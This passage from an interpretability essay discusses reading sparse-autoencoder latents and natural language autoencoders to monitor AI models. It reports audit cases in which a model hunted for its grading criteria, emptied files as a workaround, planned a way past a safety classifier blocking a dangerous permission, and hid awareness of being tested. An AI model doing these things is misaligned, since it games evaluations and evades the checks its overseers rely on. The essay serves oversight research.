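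This process avoids most of the extra work that a high k creates, because it keeps one number per monitored latent for the whole transcript. In one case, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched for files that might contain the grading criteria for its task. In another, the model had to delete files but had no tool to do it, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt and shame fired as it considered this workaround.

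Even when a latent's meaning is clear, it can be hard to tell what its activation implies. In one incident, a safety classifier stopped the model from adding a dangerous permission to a script, and the model planned a way around it. Latents for evasion and secrecy fired, though the text mentioned neither. Another tool, which describes activations in words, indicated that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents showed the model was getting around a check, but did not show that it considered this wrong.

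Natural language autoencoders may be a substitute for reading lists of latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another copy to reconstruct the vector from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. A short description is much easier to read than a list of 200 labels, but it can't mention 200 features, so it leaves out more as the number of active latents (k) rises. Anthropic also warns that the descriptions may include invented details.

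The need for such tools seems to be growing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of breaking a model down completely into understandable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. That work depends more on good detectors for particular concepts than on a full inventory of a model's features.

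### If software does the reading

The reading times in the first table assume a human reader. If each latent has one clear meaning and a program reads them, a k of 1,000 might require only some extra computing.

Some programs analyse latents without using their meanings. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a classifier to check a model's reasoning from the shape of its attribution graphs. The classifier's inputs include the number of active latents, how many remain after pruning and how much influence comes from error nodes. Other programs organise the latents for a human reader. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) merges latents that have the same role and name into a single node, which Ameisen and colleagues had done by hand.

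Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, are understandable without any dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives this some support. It found that many transcoder latents are really single neurons, especially in later layers, though in early layers at most a third were. Reading neurons directly would make the list longer, since the Gemma 3 models described earlier need more than 3,000 neurons per layer to keep their accuracy. Only software could read that many, and Cammarata expects AI agents to run the experiments that test explanations.

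A program that does rely on meanings needs a label for each latent, and labels are a weak point. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) argue in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* that the main bottleneck is now finding the relevant latents rather than learning them. They had a language model label 36,864 latents of a small model using the 16 texts that most activated each one, then built a map that groups similar labels. At least six latents got nearly the same label, for arrows, bullets and other interface symbols. Labels based on the strongest activations also don't describe what weaker ones mean.

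Labels can be wrong even for simple concepts. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought a latent detected sums ending in 5, when it actually detected a number ending in 6 being added to a number ending in 9. They noticed the mistake because they could test every pair of two-digit numbers, but it is impossible to test every example of a concept like deception.

Labeling mistakes matter more when k, the number of latents active per token, is high. Suppose a program searches a transcript for latents related to deception, and one active latent in 10,000 matches by mistake. In one layer of a 1,000-token transcript, that gives 5 false matches when k is 50, 20 when k is 200, and 100 when k is 1,000. To keep the number of false matches constant, the labels have to become more accurate as k rises.

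Reading labels one at a time may also miss what they mean together. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City without a latent for the city. At each token, 1,000 active latents form about half a million pairs. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggested that a model might represent deception this way, through weak activations of several latents whose labels are unrelated to deception. The same commenter cited the code-error latent as evidence against this, because suppressing it alone made the model ignore the bug.
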